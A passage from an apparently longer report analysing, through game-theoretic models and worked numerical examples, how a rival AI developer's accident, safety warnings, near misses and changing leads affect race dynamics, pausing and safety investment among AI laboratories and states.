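A laboratory can choose not to issue a warning, and advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. The rival takes this into account, so in one version of the example it estimates only a 60 percent chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced, and it speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. A developer cannot hide a blackout, and if an accident like that revealed the same evidence, the rival would speed up every time. However, the model does not include a setback, and the effect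 reverses if the rival cannot overcome the advanced laboratory's lead.

Knowing a rival's position can also make a developer less careful. In the earlier example of an inquiry, A has a capability of 1 and does not know B's, the enmity is 0.8, and the maximum capability is 2. With a moderate amount of luck in the race (m = 10), the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues give A a safety level of about 0.58 before the inquiry. If A learns that its lead is 0.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.35. It becomes more careful only if it learns that its lead exceeds about 0.49.

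The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed American policymakers that they had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. The United States launched its first satellite four months later, so the two countries had been close. By contrast, South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and avoided setting off a race with its rivals.

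An accident may also reveal which methods work, which makes the race depend less on luck and become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States could forecast how long the work would take. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States then spent far more on development and less on safety relative to performance. If B's blackout proves that a particular training method produces a powerful system, other developers may respond the same way.

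### Near misses and hidden accidents

Developers can often keep smaller failures to themselves. If half of all accidents stay secret, a year with no reported accidents at a careful B lowers A's belief in danger from 30 percent to 28, instead of 26. A may also read too much into B's decision to continue. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see each other's choices but not the results. A player that keeps experimenting may have had a success, so the others are encouraged to continue too. The players can end up experimenting too much. An AI developer could take a rival's steady progress as a sign that its tests went well, even though the rival has had several near misses.

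One remedy is to make developers report failures promptly. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) study how people adopt an innovation while learning from earlier users. They find that the best policy discloses bad news immediately and delays good news, and they note that this is consistent with existing rules that require prompt reports of fatal breakdowns.

In Keller and Rady's model, though, players who are already fairly pessimistic but still experimenting would turn down a free piece of weak evidence. It would help each of them decide, but it would also change how much the others experiment, and the harm from that change can outweigh the benefit. A minor near miss could be evidence of this kind.

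Developers could instead report near misses confidentially to those who can fix the problem. In the example from *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61 to 8 percent when a confidential channel is added, and reporting reduces accident risk by more than six times as much. But a rival that never hears about a near miss cannot learn from it, so confidential reports would need to lead to fixes or warnings that reach other developers without revealing who had the problem.

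## Whether higher perceived risk slows a race

To isolate the effect of perceived risk, suppose a developer learns from a rival's accident that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, but the accident doesn't change the lead. In Tan's model of preemption, the developer still has no reason to slow down, however bad the disaster would be. But in the RAND model, enough fear makes a joint pause stable. Both models have two evenly matched competitors and a disaster that harms both, so their different results must come from other assumptions.

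### Two thresholds for deployment

In Tan's model, two states are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the game ends when one of them deploys it. The technology has a value, V, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the first state to deploy gets all of V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each state loses C, measured here in the same units as V and I. The expected payoffs are:

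- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)C − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)C

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)C, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. A state with no rival would deploy only if its expected payoff were positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)C)/π. The table gives both thresholds for I = 1 and π = 0.5.

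| Cost of disaster C | Preemption threshold | Threshold for a positive expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 |

Suppose V is 4. When C is 5, a state gets −1.5 by deploying first and −2.5 by coming second. When C is 10, it gets −4 and −5. Deploying first is better by 1 in both cases, even though the state expects a loss from it. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Greater fear widens this range but doesn't move the preemption threshold.

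In the model, states race because coming second does not protect them from a disaster. Losing to a safe rival has a payoff of zero and a disaster has a payoff of −C, so defeat is much better than disaster. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article for general readers from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead explains the race by saying that states see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe, an assumption the formal result does not need.

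The two states also don't have to fear the disaster equally. Each compares its own two payoffs, so its C cancels out regardless of its rival's C. For C to cancel, though, the disaster must be equally likely whichever state deploys.

### Why a warning shot might change little

A "warning shot" is a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. Tan's examples include a market crash set off by a trading agent and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, so B's blackout would count as one. Tan argues that a warning shot is unlikely to slow the race by itself, because it raises C, and the preemption threshold does not depend on C.

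An accident can also lower π, which does raise the preemption threshold, because a state is less likely to collect the prize. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.5. This stops a race only if V was already close to the threshold. If V is 8, both states still want to deploy first.

Tan allows for one way a warning shot could work, by frightening governments into changing the payoffs. If a regulator makes a developer privately liable for 5 when it deploys an unsafe system, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 7. If C is 5, a liability of 10 raises the threshold to 12, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states together. Developers would have to post the money before deployment. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin, but thinks the method could work for survivable accidents.

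Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that such remedies need an authority that can coerce the players, and none exists above states. The paper proposes a voluntary body that would arrange resource-sharing deals between laboratories and spend its fees on safety research. Because the deals would speed up the race, the plan works only if the research makes systems safer without making them much more capable.

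Tan argues that fear does not slow a race, because the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But the expected value of AI was also rising, which would have encouraged acceleration even if fear was holding developers back. Roussel and colleagues conclude instead that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. Neither argument isolates the effect of fear, because other things changed over the same periods.

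### Developers that think they are safer

An accident can speed up the race if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose A believes that its system would be safe with probability 0.6 and B's with probability 0.5. Coming second now exposes A to a greater chance of disaster than deploying first, so C no longer cancels. A's preemption threshold becomes

(I − C × (A's safety − B's safety))/A's safety.

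| B's safety, as A sees it | A's threshold if C = 5 | A's threshold if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.42 | Below 0 |

B's accident can lower A's threshold by making A less confident in B's precautions and by making a disaster seem worse to A. If the threshold is zero or less, A would deploy even a nearly worthless technology to keep B from deploying first. A therefore has a reason to hurry if it decides that B was careless. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

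Both developers can believe that they are the safer one, in which case greater fear of a disaster makes both of them hurry. But a developer that thinks it is less safe than its rival becomes more cautious as a disaster looks worse. For example, if A thinks that its own system is safe with probability 0.5 and B's with probability 0.6, A's threshold rises from 3 to 4 when C rises from 5 to 10. An accident of its own could persuade a developer that it is less safe than its rival.

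### When fear makes a joint pause possible

In the RAND model, a joint pause is stable once each country's expected loss from racing exceeds its gain from racing alone, which was 0.24 in the earlier example. Suppose an accident raises A's estimate of the expected loss to 0.4, while B's remains at 0.1. B still gains by racing whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries share one assessment of the risk. A highly visible accident could help create that shared assessment, since each country would know that the other had seen it.

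A joint pause can hold at a much lower perceived risk if the countries can respond to each other over time. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and someone might build AGI in any of them. Suppose the chance is 10 percent per round and speed does not affect profits along the way. Each country holds back until the other races, then races from that point on. With the same gain from racing alone as before, the joint pause is stable once the expected loss exceeds 0.024, a tenth of the earlier figure. A country that breaks the pause has an advantage for only one round, and then faces a dangerous race to the end.

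This figure is probably too optimistic. In the model, a head start gained in one round disappears in the next, whereas a real developer would keep some of it. The threat of retaliation also works only if each country can tell when the other has sped up, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. The countries start by sabotaging each other, and repeated play makes the competition worse. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

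### How sure a developer is that its rival will deploy

If the rival is certain to race, the shared cost cancels out in both the RAND model and Tan's. The models differ because Tan's starts with a race already under way and does not include an outcome in which neither state deploys.

Suppose we add an outcome missing from Tan's model, in which neither state deploys and both get zero. With V = 4 and C = 5, A gets −1.5 by deploying first and −2.5 by coming second. A therefore prefers to hold back if B will too, but to go first if B is about to deploy. This is a coordination game, and the same is true throughout the "suicide region". Greater fear widens the range of values at which states might deploy at an expected loss, but a joint pause would also be stable at those values.

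A's choice then depends on how likely it thinks B is to deploy if A waits. A should deploy first only if it puts that chance above 60 percent when C is 5, or above 80 percent when C is 10. The more A fears a disaster, the higher this threshold, and fear stops affecting A's choice only if A is certain that B will deploy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such certainty unrealistic and take no position on what a state that had it should do. They argue that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, since racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. In July 2025 they did not think that a race to AGI had begun. They pointed to governments' modest investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download.

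Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and the threshold for a first strike, (I + (1 − π)C)/π, rises with the cost of war. But the comparison assumes that the other side holds back in the nuclear case and deploys in the AI case. Tan's reason is that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while the loser of an AI race could not punish the winner. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues instead that, if disaster is likely enough, the AI race has the same structure as a nuclear standoff, in which both powers would rather have peace but each would rather strike first than be struck.

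### Whether waiting makes anyone safer

The shared harm from a disaster cancels out of a state's decision only if the state also cannot reduce the danger by waiting while its rival races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, waiting reduces the danger slightly, because a state that pauses might still win, and its system would then be safe. With two equal states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the pausing state has an 18 percent chance of winning against a racing rival, and its pause lowers the overall chance of disaster from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

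That small reduction is worth more when a disaster would be worse. Their formulas give the following results for equal states, with C again measured relative to the value of winning.

| Cost of disaster C | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

If an accident raises C from 1 to 3, a joint pause becomes possible but still depends on trust. If it raises C above 8.9, each state pauses even if it expects the other to race. Neither Tan's model nor the RAND model has this outcome. In the RAND model, the full expected cost applies if either country races, even if the more careful country finishes first.

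A pause also does more good if the losing side's system could still cause a disaster after the race. The forum post's author notes in a comment that pausing could then be the better choice whatever the rival does. But if a rival's system is just as likely to fail and will arrive just as soon, waiting achieves nothing and Tan's result holds.

### How much the winner takes

Tan assumes that the state that comes second gets almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, though they do not regard their arguments as conclusive. They think that the power to dominate rivals may require a lead of many steps in capability, and that such a lead would be hard to keep. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage or attack its data centres, and they note that AI companies' security in 2025 was too weak to stop a determined state from stealing a model. AI that rapidly improves itself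 might open up a large lead, but the leader would then be more likely to lose control of its own systems.

In Tan's model, a smaller advantage for the winner delays deployment but does not make fear matter more to the decision to go first. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, the preemption threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). With I = 1 and π = 0.5, giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the threshold from 2 to 4. C does not appear in this formula, so a frightening accident does not change the new threshold either.

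A large enough share for the loser does remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. Kapelko shows that the "suicide region" exists exactly when the expected damage, (1 − π)C, exceeds IS/(1 − 2S), where S is the loser's share. With the same values, the region disappears once that share reaches 42 percent if C is 5, or 45 percent if C is 10. The worse a disaster looks, the closer to half the loser's share must be to remove the region. If the winner takes everything, any expected damage creates the region.

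Reducing the winner's advantage has more effect in the other models. If second place in the RAND example is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2, the gain from racing alone falls from 0.24 to 0.12, so half as much fear is enough to make a joint pause stable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30 percent lowers one cutoff from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 5.9.

However, a joint pause is still possible when the winner takes everything. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and still concludes that the race is a coordination game. Whether the winner takes everything therefore affects how much fear a pause requires. Tan's stronger conclusion, that no amount of fear is enough, depends on each side being sure that the other will deploy.

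### When the rival cannot deploy

A rival's accident can remove that certainty. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the preemption threshold and consider only whether deployment has a positive expected value. That value depends on C, so fear can now affect the leader's decision.

Suppose A could deploy a system with V = 8, I = 1 and π = 0.5. The table shows what A does before and after an accident at B that could raise C, stop B from deploying, or both.

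| | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **B can deploy** | A deploys (threshold 2) | A deploys (threshold 2) |
| **B cannot deploy** | A deploys (threshold 7) | A waits (threshold 12) |

A waits only if the accident both frightens it and stops B. If the accident only frightens A, A still deploys to get ahead of B. If the accident only stops B, A deploys because it expects to gain. In this example, the risk effect therefore depends on the lead effect.

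The expected-value test shows when deploying is better than not deploying, which may be well before the best time to deploy. A leader without a rival might choose to wait even when C is 5, because more safety research would raise π. Tan does not calculate the best time. The result also requires A to know that B is out of action. A public government order to stop work would be good evidence of that, but a rumour of trouble in B's laboratory would not. A third developer able to deploy would keep up the pressure on A to deploy.

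The length of the setback matters too. In Tan's formula for safety research, the chance of failure shrinks by a constant proportion each year. Suppose A took two years to bring π to 0.5, V stays at 8, and C is 10. A would need about nine more months for deployment to have a positive expected value. If B's setback lasts only four months, π is 0.55 when B returns. The preemption threshold then applies again, and A deploys at an expected loss, with the chance of disaster down from 50 percent to 45.

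## What a leader does with a longer lead

In the last example, B's accident made A delay deployment only if it both frightened A and stopped B from deploying. A leader also chooses how fast to develop its systems in the years before deployment. A longer lead can relieve the pressure to hurry, but it can also discourage restraint, because the leader has more to lose by letting its rival catch up.

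### Patent races

In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to finish gets a patent while the others get nothing. A firm spends more only if the extra chance of winning is worth the cost. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and a month of intensive research costs 5. If the firms are level and that month raises a firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 10, so the firm pays for the research. If the firm is far behind and the month adds only 2 points, the expected gain is less than the cost, so it doesn't. A firm that falls far behind therefore spends less, which makes the leader's position safer and gives the leader less reason to spend too.

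How soon the laggard gives up depends on whether it could still overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small head start can drive rivals out unless they have some way to leapfrog the leader. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage.

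Luck makes the effect of a lead more gradual. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the laggard, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the laggard draws level. An accident at the laggard should therefore reduce effort in such a race, and an accident that brings the leader back to its rival's level should increase it. Similarly, in the "racing to the precipice" model, a longer lead makes the leader safer.

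Laboratory tests support part of this theory. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people in simulated patent races and found that effort was highest in ties, lower for leaders and lowest for laggards. But *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of the 1987 model, found that leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind, and that a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

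The theory also leaves out two features of AI development. The leader in a patent race slows down to save on research costs, and it earns nothing until it has the patent. An AI company earns money from each better model along the way, so slowing down also costs it income. AI development can also endanger people, while the theory treats research as harmless.

### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes both features. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β. The safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's full speed of 1. The hazard rate is zero until the more advanced firm passes the threshold. After that, it is either a positive constant or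 rises with the firm's distance past the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In "racing", both firms always develop at full speed. In "pacing", firms that are both at the threshold develop at speed g, so they match the progress of safety and run no risk. If one firm is ahead, the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader decides whether to wait, and usually does if its lead is short and the threshold is close.

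The "effective hazard" determines which of these is an equilibrium. It is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, from one of the paper's examples.

| Equilibria | Effective hazard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
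| Racing and pacing | Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Pacing only | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 |

Below the lower cutoff, if two firms are level, either would gain by breaking away and racing forever. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would rather pace for a while than race, even against a rival that never slows down. Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a coordination game in which both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. A higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing.

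### The price of letting a laggard catch up

The three regions do not show what happens to a given leader when its lead changes. The following calculation is this report's own, using Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, also from their example. A is on the safety threshold with a lead of Δ and expects B to pace after catching up. The values are multiples of A's current rate of profit.

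- If A races, B does too. A's profit grows at a rate of 1 while a hazard of 0.9 threatens it, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.
- If A paces beside a level rival, its profit grows at a rate of 0.5 without any hazard. This is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4.
- If A paces while B is still catching up, A's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 and B's progress lowers it at the same rate. Profit stays flat, which would be worth 1/3, or 0.333, if it lasted forever.

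Pacing therefore pays off only after B has drawn level. Until then, A would earn more by racing, if it survived. B gains on A at a speed of 0.5, so it needs 2Δ units of time to catch up, and A discounts the reward for that long. Pacing is worth

0.333 + 0.067e^(−6Δ).

This exceeds 0.345 only if Δ is below about 0.29. If the effective hazard is 0.95, racing is worth less, so the limit on Δ rises to about 0.41. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, there is no limit, because flat profits forever are worth at least as much as racing.

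| Lead Δ | Value of pacing | Hazard 0.9 (racing worth 0.345) | Hazard 0.95 (racing worth 0.339) | Hazard 1.0 (racing worth 0.333) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.370 | A paces | A paces | A paces |
| 0.20 | 0.353 | A paces | A paces | A paces |
| 0.35 | 0.341 | A races | A paces | A paces |
| 0.50 | 0.337 | A races | A races | A paces |

Suppose A leads by 0.2, the hazard is 0.9, and B has an accident that widens the lead to 0.35. If A learns nothing about the danger, it switches from pacing to racing. If the accident also raises A's estimate of the hazard to 0.95, A keeps pacing. After a larger setback at B, A's estimate has to rise further to keep it pacing, to about 0.97 with a lead of 0.5.

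The effect of a longer lead is therefore the opposite of that in the 2013 model. An accident at the laggard gives the leader more reason to press on, while an accident at the leader, as long as it stays ahead, means it loses less by waiting. The models differ because teams in the 2013 model can use a lead to take precautions without giving anything up, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the lead is a source of income that the leader gives up by waiting for the laggard. A company that sells access to its newest model is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while a government that wants one decisive military advantage is closer to the teams in the 2013 model.

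A leader can also race first and pause later. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, safety advances at 0.9, the hazard rises steeply with distance, and a leader already above the threshold does best to race a little further and then stop. This option does not change the limits above. They show that if the hazard is constant above the threshold, a leader that is going to wait should start waiting at once. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance and A starts on the threshold, spot checks at 0.9 and 0.95 showed no gain from racing first. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that a longer lead never turns a leader that would race into one that would pause.

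The sizes of these limits are only illustrative. A discount rate of 3 means that profit one unit of time away is worth 5 percent as much as profit today. With a constant hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate to 2 raises the limit from 0.29 to 0.46, because a more patient leader minds the wait less. Faster safety progress also raises the limit. With the discount rate at 3, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.52 raises the limit to 0.36, and at 0.55 there is no limit. An accident that persuades governments to fund more safety research could therefore make a leader willing to wait even if its lead has grown.

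### Bad news about the threshold

So far, A has learned from the accident that passing the threshold is more dangerous than it thought. A might instead learn that safety research is further behind than it thought, so its systems are already above the threshold. This is also bad news, but it makes A less willing to wait.

In the model, a firm that pauses above the threshold is still exposed to danger from its existing systems until safety catches up with its capability, which doesn't grow during the pause. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lead at which A will wait changes as follows.

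| A's distance above the threshold | Longest lead at which A waits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 |
| More than 0.06 | A races even if the firms are level |

This result assumes that a firm can stop developing but cannot withdraw what it has built. If A could withdraw its riskiest system and return to the threshold, the news would be much less discouraging. Rules that let a company withdraw a system without permanently losing its customers would make restraint easier after this kind of accident.

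### When the accident stops the rival for good

In the calculation above, B always recovers and develops at full speed, but an accident could also end B's programme. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. The firms keep earning from what they have already built.

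A firm whose rival has stopped continues until the hazard rate equals the proportional gain in its profit from going further. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a market share that depends on the gap between the firms' technologies. The larger the leader's lead, the sooner it stops, because a firm that is far ahead already has most of the market and gains little from further progress.

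With parameters the paper uses for that example, two active firms never go beyond a technology level of 3.47. Suppose A has reached 2.5 when an accident permanently stops B at level 2. The formula implies that A continues to 2.79 and then stops. If the accident also set B back to level 1, A's preferred stopping point would be 2.33, which it has already passed, so it would stop at once. Here a longer lead makes the leader more cautious, unlike in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

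Two differences explain this. In the market-share example, the leader gains less from further progress as its lead grows, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* each step raises the leader's profit by the same proportion however far ahead it is. A leader also keeps its lead if it stops after its rival has stopped for good, but loses it if it waits while the rival is still active. The leader's response to a longer lead therefore depends on whether it expects the rival to return to the race after its accident.

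After an accident, an AI developer is more likely to return than to disappear. A four-month government order leaves B's staff, chips and customers mostly in place, so A would have to expect B to catch up. A ban, a bankruptcy or the loss of B's investors would be closer to the case in *Racing to Ruin*.

### Whether firms can see each other stop

The value of slowing down also depends on what the laggard does after catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a lead of 0.1, a leader that paces until the laggard catches up gets 0.370 if the laggard then paces too. If the laggard keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start.

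Each firm therefore needs to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider the gap between a company's released models and the more capable ones it uses internally. Suppose two firms are level and pacing, and each sees the other's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs and never reaches the upper one, the firms can keep pacing only when the delay is short enough.

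Their formula gives the following limits for the same parameters and a constant hazard.

| Hazard rate | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any delay |

If an accident raises perceived risk, developers can therefore keep holding back even under more secrecy. An inquiry that reveals internal capabilities also helps, because rivals learn of them sooner. The 2013 model lacks this argument for openness, since its teams choose their precautions only once and cannot react to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as those from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, inside AI companies.

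*Racing to Ruin* gives a similar result for firms that stop permanently. If a rival takes too long to learn that a firm has stopped, that firm remains exposed to the rival's progress and to the danger for too long, so racing forever can be an equilibrium even though it makes disaster certain. In the paper's example, this happens once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. The formula implies that doubling the hazard rate raises that limit to 35. When news arrives quickly enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first.

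But better monitoring doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm fears its rival is a type that will never stop. Two firms can then avoid disaster by stopping together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Fast news about a rival makes it safer to stop first, but it also means that a firm loses less by breaking an agreement to stop together, because the firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped.

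In the example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, that agreement fails and stopping first is still too risky, so both race until disaster. If it is below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. But if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 5 percent, no amount of monitoring makes stopping first worthwhile.

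B's accident could raise or lower this trust. If B halts work voluntarily and publicly, A has good evidence that B is willing to stop. If an inquiry finds that B ignored its own warnings, A may conclude that B would never have stopped. A could then be less willing to stop first, even if the accident frightened A.

### From three labs to two

The models so far have two competitors. Gan models several laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Laboratories that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

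Gan sets the model's inputs so that three racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. He takes the last two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates. He then uses the model to calculate how the outcome changes if a laboratory drops out or holds back.

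| Case | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three almost stops, two race | 35% at the two that race | 20 months for those two | 57% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If an accident permanently removes one of the three laboratories, the other two slow down sharply, mainly because each now controls more of the danger. Gan assumes that the total danger at a given level of research is the same for any number of laboratories, so each accounts for half of it instead of a third, and slowing down reduces it more. Having fewer rivals also makes speed slightly less valuable. With three laboratories, arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, mostly by improving its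 chance at the prize. With two, the gain is 2.5 percent.

That assumption may not suit an accident. If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, the survivors' research is as dangerous as before, and they have only slightly more reason to slow down. Gan's formula for this case implies that the benefit they would need from a month's delay to accept it falls by only about a tenth, compared with two-fifths in the main version. The total danger still falls, because one of the three laboratories is gone. With the same inputs, the chance of catastrophe would be below 60 percent.

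A temporary setback changes the incentive to hurry much less. Gan's laboratories start level, and he notes that his model leaves out observable leads, but his formula for the prize can be used to work out how a head start would affect that incentive. If an accident puts one of three level laboratories a year behind, the other two laboratories' gain from a better chance at the prize falls by only about 3 percent. They are still level with each other, so they keep racing.

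The risk effect also works in Gan's model. Each laboratory bears the whole loss from a catastrophe and can reduce its own part of the danger, so the danger affects its decision, whereas in Tan's model it cancels out. If an accident convinced all three laboratories that the hazard was 20 percent higher at every level of research, a month's delay would save more than they require at their current speed, so they would slow down.

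### One lab's restraint and a common rule

The third row of the table also describes a laboratory that holds back by choice. It slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, but its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three followed the same rule, so one laboratory alone achieves 27 percent of the possible reduction. Under a milder restraint, where a laboratory cuts its research share to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent if only one does so and 52 percent if all three do.

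Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint does not necessarily lead its rivals to slow down. When one of several laboratories that are level in the race slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway, but speed up if it is small. His main example lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a slight slowdown has no effect on the others.

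Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more optimistic about restraint by one firm. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, reports their finding that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Commitment also matters in Gan's model, because without it a laboratory that had promised to go slowly would gain by speeding up again. An accident can supply the commitment by prompting a regulator's order, which binds B in a way that its own promise does not.

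The two models also differ in what happens to a failed competitor's resources. Gan's laboratories keep the same computing power when one of them leaves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so when there are fewer firms, each has more. In their model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they expect a loss but race anyway, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them too. With few firms, more resources can improve safety because each firm can put them into both speed and precautions. If B's engineers and chips go to its rivals after an accident, the effect on risk may depend on how many rivals there are.

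Even with only two laboratories, Gan's model gives a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. The rule works because it slows every laboratory equally, so none loses its chance at the prize. Gan finds that laboratories would also slow to the common pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. He adds that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

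On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and does not change what each company gains by going faster. The audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. But if all three laboratories in the model spent 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Gan's model does not measure how well the audits would work, so they might still catch a flaw like the one behind B's accident before it did harm.

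## How the rival that fell behind changes the outcome

In the calculations so far, B recovers from its accident and then races, paces itself or drops out. But B can also deploy a system it does not yet understand, hoping to win before A does. B's choice can change the chance of disaster more than anything A does with its longer lead.

### Why a laggard gambles

Suppose B expects to lose if it waits. Count victory as 0 for B, a safe victory by A as −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster as −1. If B deploys a system it poorly understands, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing changes and B still loses. The gamble gains B e if it wins and costs it a further 1 − e if it causes a disaster, so B gambles when

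p × e > d × (1 − e).

At an enmity of 0.3, B gambles only if victory is more than 2.3 times as likely as disaster. At 0.5, B gambles if victory is more likely than disaster. At 0.9, B gambles even if disaster is eight times as likely as victory, because losing is almost as bad for B as disaster.

B's own accident makes B more likely to lose if it waits, which favours the gamble. If the accident also makes a disaster look worse to B, B needs better odds before gambling, just as it would if enmity were lower.

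Economists have found similar behaviour in contests that endanger nobody. In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), two competitors choose between steady progress and a risky method. The laggard always chooses the risky method, however poor it is on average, until it falls so far behind that it quits. It keeps gambling for longer when the prize is larger relative to the cost of competing. If the risky method is slightly better on average than the safe one, the leader also uses it to drive out a laggard that is close to quitting. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, likewise find that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead.

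### Deploying a technology before understanding it

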